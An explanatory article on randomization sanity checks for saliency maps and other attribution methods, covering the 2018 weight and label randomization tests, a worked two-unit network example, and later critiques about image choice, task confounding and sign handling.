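# Randomization tests for saliency maps and other attribution methods

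## What a saliency map claims and how a random network can test it

An attribution method scores each feature of a given input to a model for its part in the model's output. For an image, the features are pixels, and the scores can be displayed as a saliency map, which is bright where the method assigns a lot of importance and dark where it assigns little. People use these maps to debug image classifiers and to look for biases the classifiers learned from their data. Both uses assume that the map depends on the classifier. A randomization test checks this assumption by replacing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the labels it learned from with random ones, computing the map again, and seeing whether it changes.

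*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests and motivated them by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no model or training data, so its output depends only on the image. For three photographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared this output with the maps that several common saliency methods produced for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Some of the maps closely resembled the edge picture. The edge picture also highlighted regions that a viewer would call relevant to the predicted class, although it contained no information about the classifier. The maps most like it came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also barely changed when the network's weights were randomized.

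### The attribution methods

The model is a function $S$ that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a class score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The score is usually taken before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. An attribution method returns a map $E(x)$ with one entry per feature. Since the map may also depend on the model's weights $w$, it can be written more fully as $E(x;w)$. A weight randomization test compares $E(x;w)$ with $E(x;w')$, where $w'$ is random.

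The methods that matter for these tests are the following.

- The gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x$, gives the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel changes slightly.
- Gradient times input, $x\odot\partial S_c/\partial x$, multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value ($\odot$ is the element-by-element product).
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$, often all zeros, to $x$: $(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$. Its entries sum to $S_c(x)-S_c(\bar x)$.
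- SmoothGrad averages the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the input: $\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N E(x+g_i)$, where each $g_i$ is Gaussian noise. Some authors average absolute values instead, which gives a different map.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network as usual, except that it sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU (a unit that passes positive values on and turns negative ones into zero).
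- Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, whose channels $A^k$ are coarse spatial grids of activations. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score over that channel, $\alpha_k$, and returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k)$, enlarged to the size of the image.
- Guided Grad-CAM is the element-by-element product of the Grad-CAM map and the guided backpropagation map.
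- LRP, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the class score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. In the basic rule, unit $i$ receives $R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}R_j$, so each unit $j$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and the total stays constant. Other rules change the proportions.
- SHAP scores a feature by its Shapley value, the average change in the model's output when the feature joins a set $T$ of features already present: $\phi_i=\sum_{T}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)]$. The sum runs over all sets $T$ without $i$, and $v(T)$ is the output when reference values stand in for the absent features.

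The more elaborate formulas address real problems with the plain gradient. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. The function has risen by 0.993 from its value at zero, but it has flattened out and its gradient is only 0.034, which makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients returns the full 0.993. But each change to the formula also changes how the map depends on the weights. For a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new map. If a method multiplies the gradient by the image or discards part of the signal, its map is not guaranteed to change with the weights, so that dependence needs to be tested.

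### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Attribution methods are hard to judge on real photographs and real classifiers because there is usually no correct map to compare theirs with. Part of the difficulty, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains, is that the method has to infer $d$ unknown scores from a single prediction, and infinitely many sets of scores fit. Axioms, such as the requirement that the scores sum to the prediction, narrow the choice but don't guarantee that the remaining sets of scores are useful.

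A second difficulty is that a feature's importance depends on what the input is compared with. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients with baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature $1/2$. With baseline $(1,0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct, because the first explains the change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and the second explains a change in $x_2$ alone. Without a stated comparison, the question of which pixels mattered has no single answer.

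The exceptions come from artificial data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of separate parts such as beaks and wings. An experimenter can remove a wing cleanly and take the fall in the model's output as the wing's true importance. In a natural photograph, whatever fills the hole left by the wing may also affect the classifier. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that artificial cases cover only the ways of working that an experimenter can induce in a model, so a method that finds a planted wing may still go wrong on whatever a medical classifier has learned on its own.

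Without a correct map to compare against, the scores that people use to grade maps can't be verified either. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls this the challenge of unverifiability. One can still check whether a metric gives consistent results under consistent conditions. Agreement between methods doesn't make up for the lack of a correct map either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

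In practice, people often judge a saliency map by whether it looks sensible. A map looks sensible when it highlights what a person would look at, but the model may rely on something else. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People might reject an accurate map of that classifier because it highlighted the snow, and accept an inaccurate one that highlighted the animal's face. *Statistics and explainability* (2024) calls this a vicious cycle, because the explanations people reject for defying their expectations include those that could have revealed that a model works in an unexpected way. Agreement with human judgment is usually called plausibility, and agreement with what the model actually computes is called faithfulness.

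A saliency map can also look like the output of an edge detector and still depend on the trained weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps can look this way, and tests it by re-initializing every weight of a classifier and recomputing the maps for 100 ImageNet images. The new maps had a mean correlation of 0.278 with the old ones, and the intersection of their highlighted areas was only 4.2% of the combined area. Some resemblance remains, but the maps clearly depend on the trained weights.

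### The argument from a random network

A random network gets around the missing answer key. Nobody knows what the correct map for a trained classifier is, but everybody knows what a network with random weights has learned from its data, namely nothing. The reasoning from there is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio. Let $m$ be what an analyst observes about a map, say that its bright region covers the bird. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the network learned to recognize the bird by its shape, and $H_0$ that it has random weights and learned nothing. Bayes' theorem gives

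$$\frac{P(H_1\mid m)}{P(H_0\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid H_1)}{P(m\mid H_0)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the bright region covers the bird in 90 of 100 photographs, whether the network has trained or random weights. The ratio is then 1, so seeing the bird lit up should not change the analyst's confidence. If the bright region covered the bird in only 30 of the 100 photographs with random weights, the ratio would be 3, and even odds would become three to one.

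The analyst knows that the real network was trained, so $H_0$ is not a realistic possibility and serves only as a baseline. If a map fits "learned nothing" as well as it fits "learned the bird's shape", it can't be evidence for the second. This argument doesn't depend on the prior odds, about which people may disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* uses the name likelihoodism for the view that statisticians should consider only whether evidence raises or lowers the support for one hypothesis over another, and the control requires only that comparison.

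If $E(x;w)$ depended only on the image, as an edge detector's output does, the ratio would be 1 for every pair of hypotheses about the weights, including two rival accounts of what the network learned. A test on one trained network shows only that the map doesn't distinguish that network from an untrained one. A different set of weights might still change the map.

The ratio also depends on which aspect of the map the analyst reads. *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives a clear example with KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP values, and the related method LIME. Both typically split an image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), hide some of them, and fit a linear model to the resulting scores. After a test re-initialized the layers of two classifiers from output to input, the local edge directions in the old and new maps still correlated at about 0.86, but the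 pixel rankings correlated only weakly. The edge directions changed little because the superpixels come from the image. So the crisp outline of a bird in such a map is not evidence about the network, but the ranking of the bird's patches above the sky's may be.

The same control has a well-known precedent in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple comparisons, returned brain regions predictive of emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It proposes the random network as an explicit null hypothesis for interpretability methods in general.

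### Four claims and the comparisons they need

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also identifies an error that random networks help to expose, which is measuring a different quantity from the one the claim is about. This happens easily with saliency maps because the same map can accompany at least four different claims.

One claim people make from a saliency map is about what a particular model computes, for instance that a classifier relied on the snow in an image. A map that supports such a claim should depend on the model's weights, and the weight randomization test is the right way to check whether it does. Showing that the snow mattered also requires something like an occlusion test, which hides the pixels the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls.

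Someone may instead claim that a saliency map shows what the model learned about the relation between images and labels. This claim can be tested by comparing the map with one from a network of the same architecture trained on shuffled labels. A large network can memorize arbitrary labels, but shuffled ones can't teach it which features go with which correct label. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If an explanation stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

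A map can also carry information about the architecture. Convolutional networks have useful structure even before training. Adebayo and colleagues mention earlier work in which randomly initialized networks, fitted to a single image, could remove noise or fill in missing parts. If a claim is about what the architecture favours, a map that changes little when the weights are randomized does not count against it. A more informative test would compare different architectures, each with random weights.

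Finally, the claim may only be about where the object is. This can be checked against an outline drawn by a person, without reference to the classifier's weights. It is a mistake to treat success at this task as evidence for one of the other claims. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop disease, found that SmoothGrad pointed at the diseased spot more often than Grad-CAM. On 40 images of apple plants, however, the SmoothGrad maps kept a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals when the final classifier's weights were randomized, and 0.81 when the last feature block's were too. For Grad-CAM the correlations were 0.39 and 0.37. The SmoothGrad correlation did fall to between 0.20 and 0.32 when the randomization reached earlier blocks, so those maps do depend on learned weights, but very little on those in the layers closest to the diagnosis. The maps may be good for finding spots on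 a leaf but of little use to a plant pathologist who wants to know why the model chose one disease over another.

### Sensitivity and invariance together

Whatever the claim is, the map should change when the thing the claim is about changes, and stay the same under changes irrelevant to the claim. Adebayo and colleagues stress the first requirement. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the data or the model that don't affect its output, and one can reject a method for any task that is incompatible with its invariances.

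The second side is needed because sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that ignored the model and drew new random noise each time would do well on any test that rewards only change. A map also shouldn't respond to every change in the weights. For example, doubling all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function exactly the same, so a map of which pixels affect the output should not change. Sarpong and Commey list this requirement, called implementation invariance, among the standard axioms: two networks that compute the same function should receive identical attributions.

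A map must meet both requirements to count as evidence, but meeting them isn't enough. If every gradient map were flipped left to right, the flipped maps would change exactly as much as the originals under new weights and be just as unaffected by the doubling and halving, but they would highlight the wrong pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) provides a less contrived example. It ran the test on images built from two objects, only one of which determines the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on those tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

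Guided backpropagation passed there after failing in 2018, which also shows that the result can depend on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good attribution method should be sensitive to the model's parameters, but argues that a method can fail the test even if it is sensitive to them, for reasons that include the choice of task and the removal of plus and minus signs from the scores before the comparison. When the test finds little change in a map, it may therefore be because the method ignores the weights or because the test couldn't detect the difference.

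## Running the weight and label randomization tests

Both tests borrow from statistics the idea of comparing a result from real data with results from deliberately scrambled data. Statisticians usually finish such a comparison with a p-value, but in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues computed none and set no threshold for how much a map has to change. They looked at pairs of maps, plotted several similarity scores, and used both to judge which methods depended on the model. People have since disputed both the procedure and the judgements.

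### The weight randomization test

The weight test needs a trained network, some images and an attribution method. It involves no further training, so it takes little compute.

1. Choose an image $x$ and a class $c$, and compute the map $E(x;w)$ with the trained weights $w$.
2. Choose which layers to re-initialize, and replace every trained value in them with a random draw. In a convolutional network this covers the biases and the batch-normalization variables (which rescale the signals between layers) as well as the filter weights.
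3. Compute the map again, $E(x;w')$, for the same image and the same class.
4. Rescale both maps so that their values lie between −1 and 1, display them side by side, and compute one or more similarity scores.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next choice of layers, until none are left.
6. Repeat the series for other images, and with random values from a different distribution.

The class has to stay the same in step 3 because a network with random weights will often give its highest score to a different class. A method can return different maps for two classes even when the weights are identical, so a difference caused by changing the class could be mistaken for sensitivity to the weights.

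Adebayo and colleagues chose the layers for step 2 in three ways.

- Full randomization re-initializes every layer at once, so nothing that the network learned survives.
- Top-down randomization, which they called cascading randomization, starts with the layer that produces the class scores and works cumulatively towards the input. After the first step only the top layer is random, and after the last step the whole network is.
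- Independent randomization re-initializes a single layer and leaves all the others as training left them. The next run restores that layer and re-initializes another.

Most of the networks that these procedures create are partly trained and partly random. Halfway through a top-down series, the lower layers still detect the patterns they learned, but random upper layers combine their responses into class scores, so the network's predictions are already useless. A map that has changed little by this point might depend on the lower layers and not on the upper ones. Independent randomization can help to separate the effects of the lower and upper layers.

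Adebayo and colleagues mainly tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They used a widely distributed pre-trained version with a top-five accuracy of 93.9%, the share of images for which the correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes. They re-initialized it in 17 steps, which their plots list in order: one for the layer that produces the class scores, eleven for the Inception blocks (each of which contains filters of several sizes), and five for the ordinary convolutional layers near the input.

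They also tested two much smaller networks on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (similar images of clothing). One was a convolutional network with two layers of 5×5 filters (32 filters, then 64), a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs. The other was a multilayer perceptron, which has only fully connected layers. The appendix lists two hidden layers for it, of 2,500 and 1,500 units, but the plots label three, so it's worth checking the code before repeating the experiment. The convolutional network had a test accuracy of 99.2% and the perceptron 98.7%.

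Adebayo and colleagues drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. For the small convolutional network, the distribution had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. They got the same results when they repeated the tests with a uniform distribution.

They scored each pair of maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. For the ImageNet photographs they added SSIM, which compares matching patches, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. All four scores are near zero when a map is paired with pure noise, but they can differ sharply for real maps.

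### A network small enough to work by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how a map can stay the same while the model changes. Let the input be $x=(2,1)$. The hidden units are ReLUs without biases, with incoming weights $(1,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so their activations are

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2+1)=3,\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,4-1)=3.$$

The output is $S=v_1h_1+v_2h_2$, and the trained output weights are $v=(1,-1)$, which gives $S=0$.

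Both hidden units are active, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}=v_1(1,1)+v_2(2,-1)=(1,1)-(2,-1)=(-1,2).$$

Raising the first feature lowers the output, and raising the second increases it. On the backward pass, the signal reaching the first unit is 1 and the signal reaching the second is −1. Guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero, which leaves

$$\max(0,v_1)\,(1,1)+\max(0,v_2)\,(2,-1)=(1,1).$$

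The first step of a top-down test is to draw new output weights. The table shows the results for two possible draws, with gradient times input in the last column.

| Output weights | Output $S$ | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,-1)$, trained | 0 | $(-1,2)$ | $(1,1)$ | $(-2,2)$ |
| $(2,-0.5)$, random | 4.5 | $(1,2.5)$ | $(2,2)$ | $(2,2.5)$ |
| $(-1,1)$, random | 0 | $(1,-2)$ | $(2,-1)$ | $(2,-2)$ |

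With the weights $(2,-0.5)$, guided backpropagation returns $(2,2)$, which after rescaling is the same map as $(1,1)$, even though the model's output has gone from 0 to 4.5. Raising the first feature also now increases the output instead of lowering it, a reversal that appears in the gradient but not in the guided backpropagation map.

Guided backpropagation does depend on the output weights, but an analyst who stopped here would conclude that it doesn't. With the draw $(-1,1)$, the surviving signal passes through the other hidden unit, and the map becomes $(2,-1)$. This changes the ranking of the features and gives the second a negative score.

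One draw is therefore not enough. Suppose that each output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other, so that each of the four sign combinations has probability 1/4. If $v_1$ is positive and $v_2$ negative, the map is a multiple of $(1,1)$, as before. If both are positive, guided backpropagation removes nothing and returns the ordinary gradient. If only $v_2$ is positive, the map is a multiple of $(2,-1)$. If both are negative, the map is blank. For this network, a single draw thus has a 1/4 chance of misleading us by reproducing the trained picture exactly, but the chance that five independent draws all do so is $(1/4)^5$, or about one in a thousand.

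A network with thousands of hidden units probably varies less from draw to draw, since about half the signals will be positive every time. Repeating the test with several draws and reporting the spread would show whether it does.

The draw $(-1,1)$ also causes a problem for the gradient, because the new gradient, $(1,-2)$, is the negative of the old one. If the analyst takes absolute values before comparing, the gradient appears unchanged, while guided backpropagation has changed from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$. With this draw and this way of comparing, the two methods' results are reversed.

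The last column shows a milder version of the same problem. The absolute values of gradient times input go from $(2,2)$ to $(2,2.5)$ or back to $(2,2)$, so a picture that ignores signs hardly changes, although the signs do. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same values as gradient times input in this network, because both hidden units are active along the whole line from zero to $x$, which keeps the gradient constant.

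Guided backpropagation can also respond to randomizing one layer but not another. In the next top-down step, we keep the output weights $(2,-0.5)$ and draw new weights $(1,-0.5)$ and $(1,2)$ for the hidden units, which both stay active on this input. The guided backpropagation map changes to $2\times(1,-0.5)=(2,-1)$, although it didn't change when we drew new output weights.

### What the 2018 weight tests found

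The gradient map changed when Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized the weights, and so did the Grad-CAM map. They counted both methods as passing.

They reported no change at all in the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM on any network or data set, however much of the network was random. When they re-initialized one layer at a time, the maps stayed almost the same, whichever layer it was. Both methods therefore failed the weight randomization test, but the two results are not independent, since Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation.

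Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to classify. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. The maps were also still similar by SSIM, the edge-direction score and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So the outline is weak evidence about the weights, but the signs of the attributions depend on them.

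The scores complicate the division into passes and failures in two more ways. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were practically identical, so that score gives no reason to pass the gradient and fail the other two. By SSIM, Grad-CAM stayed about as similar to its original as guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did, with all three clustered at the top of the plot, so someone with only that plot would have counted Grad-CAM as a failure. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may be why SSIM rates them as alike even when the bright region has moved.

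Adebayo and colleagues trained Inception v4, a successor of Inception v3, to predict a child's age in months from an X-ray of the bones, using radiographs from a Radiological Society of North America competition. They then computed the guided backpropagation map of one radiograph twice, once with the trained network and once after re-initializing all of its weights. The two maps were almost indistinguishable.

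This comparison was made by eye on a single image, but it shows how the problem could arise in practice. A radiologist might be reassured to see that the trained network's map traced the bones, but a network that had learned nothing about bones or ages produced the same tracing.

### The label randomization test

The label randomization test compares saliency maps from a properly trained network with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. Unlike a network with random weights, the latter has learned a great deal, but none of it is useful for classifying new images.

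1. Shuffle the training labels among the images. Each class keeps its number of examples. With ten classes of equal size, about one image in ten keeps its correct label by luck.
2. Train a network of the same architecture on the shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%.
3. Check its accuracy on test images with their true labels. It should be at chance, which is about 10% for ten equal classes.
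4. Take a fixed set of test images, and compute the maps for the network trained on true labels and for the network trained on shuffled ones.
5. Compare each pair of maps as in the weight test.

The 95% requirement ensures that the second network has learned the shuffled labels. A network that stopped training early might still be close to its random starting weights, and the comparison would be little more than another weight test. Adebayo and colleagues knew the requirement was achievable because Zhang and others had already shown that large networks can fit random labels. That work had a different purpose, but it inspired the test. The accuracy check in step 3 confirms that the network has learned nothing that carries over to new images.

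The label randomization test takes much more computation than the weight test because it requires training a network from scratch, and memorizing arbitrary labels may take longer than learning real ones. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so their results cover small images and small networks and don't show what would happen to maps of ImageNet photographs.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps visibly changed, which they hadn't done in the weight test, but they still looked plausible. For an image of the digit 0, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels had positive scores across most of the digit. Someone who saw only that map would have had little reason to suspect that the network couldn't recognize digits.

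Integrated gradients and gradient times input behaved much as they had under random weights. Many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit was still clear. MNIST makes this especially likely because its background pixels are zero, so gradient times input leaves the background blank whatever the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues saw similar effects on Fashion MNIST, and thought an analyst judging by eye alone could conceivably mistake maps from the network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones.

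Two networks trained on the same true labels from different random starting weights will also give somewhat different maps, and the design does not measure this variation. If their maps differ as much as those from the true-label and shuffled-label networks, the test does not show that the labels affect the maps. The analyst could measure the variation by training a third network on the true labels from new starting weights.

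Shuffling every label is also far more drastic than most real labelling errors. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested a more realistic case in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of the training labels flipped, and it reached a test accuracy of 88%. For each mislabelled image, they compared this network's map with the map from a network that had seen the image with its correct label. The maps looked alike for every method they tried, including the gradient, with SSIM values from 0.73 to 0.99. So a method can respond strongly when all the labels are random and still be little help in finding a few wrong ones.

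### How the dispute began

The argument over these results started before the main paper appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop version, made the broader claim that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, both visually and numerically. It proposed that this happened because features from the lower layers dominate the explanations, and the architecture strongly influences what those layers represent, even before training.

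Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They showed integrated gradients maps for MNIST digits as they re-initialized a network from the top down. Below each map they printed the sum of its raw scores, which approximates the difference between the class scores of the digit and an all-black image, and so tracks the model's output. In the small network above, this sum is 0 with the trained weights and 4.5 with the output weights $(2,-0.5)$, although the map without signs hardly changes.

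Rescaling every map to the range from −1 to 1 discards the sum of its scores. In the main paper, Adebayo and colleagues conceded that their rescaling might hide special properties of some methods, including this one. They argued that such properties usually can't be seen in a picture and wouldn't affect how people perceive the map. Both points seem right. The raw scores of integrated gradients contain information about the weights, but a person looking at the rescaled picture may still be unable to tell a trained network from a random one. The remaining dispute is whether a test of the method should compare the numbers it returns or the pictures people look at, and in particular whether to keep the signs.

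The main paper also replaced the general claim about explanations with separate results for each method. It described the tests as checks to run before using a method and stated that it was not judging existing methods. The results still read like a judgment, especially of guided backpropagation.

A 2020 study with the same first author reached a narrower conclusion about guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues re-initialized VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, from the top down and compared maps for 200 images. Guided backpropagation and several other kinds of modified backpropagation, including some forms of LRP, were invariant to the weights of the higher layers. The 2018 finding had been that the guided backpropagation map did not change, however much of the network was random. The later finding allows for the possibility that the maps depend on the lower layers, as the guided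 backpropagation map did in the small network when the hidden weights changed. It is still a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a classifier chose one class over another, because the higher layers turn the network's features into class scores.

The same study also tested whether people would notice from the maps that a model had been randomized. Fifty-four participants acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog breed classifier. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the model for sale. For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model trained on random labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1.

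The participants spotted the bad model, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They also rejected a model with a re-initialized top layer, and rarely gave the maps as their reason in either case. Adebayo and colleagues had used randomization tests to help choose the three methods for this study, so doing relatively well on such tests did not make the maps useful for spotting bad models. They cautioned that people might rely on the maps more in a task they know less about. Few people could tell from an X-ray whether a predicted bone age was wrong, for example.

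Other critics have since objected to randomizing layers from the top down, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objected to the choice of images. Researchers have nevertheless used the tests on more than the classifiers studied in 2018. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to models that locate objects in a picture as well as name them.

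The top-down weight test is also still used on new architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier designed to produce its own saliency maps, and compares those maps before and after re-initializing the weights. It measures similarity with rank correlation on absolute values, as in 2018, and adds Pearson correlation. The maps changed considerably, though their similarity was higher by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model actually uses. The test can't establish this, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

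## Choosing images and tasks on which a difference can show

An MNIST picture contains only a white digit on a black background. A network trained to name digits has to use the digit, and an untrained network will also respond mostly to it, because the black background barely activates the random filters. The two networks' saliency maps may then look alike even if the attribution method depends heavily on the weights. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld made this objection to the 2018 tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They added that ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since a typical photograph shows one centred object that matches the label.

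Suppose 95% of a trained network's attribution falls on the digit in an image, and 93% of a random network's does. The test can then show almost no difference between them. If the image also contains a square that is unrelated to the label, the trained network's map might put 90% on the digit while the random network's map splits evenly between the two objects.

Applied work often uses images of the first kind. *FedXCrop* uses photographs of a single leaf on a uniform background. A map unrelated to the leaf would have about 60% of its attribution on the leaf by chance, compared with 70% to 78% for the maps from the trained networks.

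### The task as a common cause

Yona and Greenfeld restate the weight randomization test as a causal question, asking how much the saliency map changes when a trained network replaces a random one. Their causal graph includes the task $T$ (a joint distribution of images and labels), the image $X$, a variable $M$ that records whether the network is trained or random, and the saliency map $S$. Arrows run from $X$ and $M$ to $S$, because the map depends on both the image and the network. Arrows also run from $T$ to $M$, because the trained network learned that task, and from $T$ to $X$, because the test images come from it.

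The graph therefore connects $M$ to $S$ by a second route, $M\leftarrow T\rightarrow X\rightarrow S$. Statisticians call this a back-door path, because it starts with an arrow into $M$ and can create an association that isn't an effect of $M$. The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately for each task and average the results:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\left[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\right]\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

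Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random one. If the sum includes only the ordinary task, it reduces to the 2018 test.

Suppose the task is equally likely to be naming a digit or detecting whether its bottom half has been deleted. In the second task, every other image has its bottom half deleted, so an intact digit is twice as likely to come from the first task, and the weights in the sum are 2/3 and 1/3. If the trained and random maps are identical on the first task and differ by $D$ on the second, then $\Lambda(x)=D/3$. The method passes even though its map didn't change on the ordinary digit-naming task.

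The graph doesn't quite justify calling this confounding, because $\Lambda(x)$ holds the image fixed at $x$, which blocks the back-door path through $X$. The task still matters because networks trained on different tasks have different weights, so the effect of training on the map varies from task to task. Averaging over tasks can hide the number an analyst needs. Someone debugging a digit classifier cares about the first term, which is zero, and $D/3$ doesn't explain why. However, the second task shows that the method's maps can depend on the weights, whereas the zero alone might have suggested that they never do.

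### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld built three such tasks to test whether they make a difference in practice. They compared plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps from trained networks with those from random networks.

In the first experiment, a network learned to detect perfectly whether half of a digit had been deleted. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's.

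Next they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the addition and another to classify the digit. Both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. Given the same picture, each network's map highlighted the object it had learned to classify, and both maps differed from the random network's. This design is the most informative of the three because it compares two well-trained networks as well as a trained and a random one. Since the picture is the same, the difference between the two trained networks' maps has to come from the weights.

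The last task used TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel photographs. Yona and Greenfeld split ten classes into two groups of five, one including acorns and espressos and the other including woks and baboons. They made each test image by joining one photograph from each group in random positions, and labeled it according to the photograph from the first group. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, to an accuracy of about 0.77. For a cup of espresso next to a baboon, both methods' maps from the fine-tuned network had positive scores only on the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet18 and from the pre-trained network before fine-tuning had positive scores on both photographs. The pre-trained network could recognize objects but hadn't learned which photograph decided the label.

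These examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never change with the weights, because one clear counterexample is enough. They support the paper's other conclusion less well, that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. Judging that requires knowing how much each map changed, but the paper prints example maps without similarity scores or repeated random draws. It also covers only two methods. Because the random networks had no trained layers left, guided backpropagation maps could have changed even if they depend only on the lower layers.

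A second visible object doesn't guarantee that the maps will differ, either. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a network could get 80% of the images right from the watermark alone. A second set had the watermark on half of the photographs of each animal, and a third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks per set, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

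The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Their AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat) was 0.92 on similar test images and fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Clark and colleagues then divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. For all five attribution methods they tried, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%.

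This result doesn't directly contradict the experiments with digits and shapes. Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, two forms of LRP and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), and ignored the signs of the attributions. The watermark and the animal were also both useful to a network trained on the first set, whereas only one of Yona and Greenfeld's objects decided the label. A network trained on the second set might even need the watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath, so a high score there would not necessarily be a mistake. But an analyst would have learned very little from these maps about which networks relied on the watermark.

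### When the input is part of the formula

Some methods put the picture directly into the map. In integrated gradients, the multiplier $x-\bar x$ contains the outline of every object regardless of the network's weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the top-down test on an Inception network with and without this multiplier, using ten random draws at each step. The SSIM between the maps before and after randomization was almost half as high without the multiplier. By the third step, the maps without it looked random, while those with it still showed the picture.

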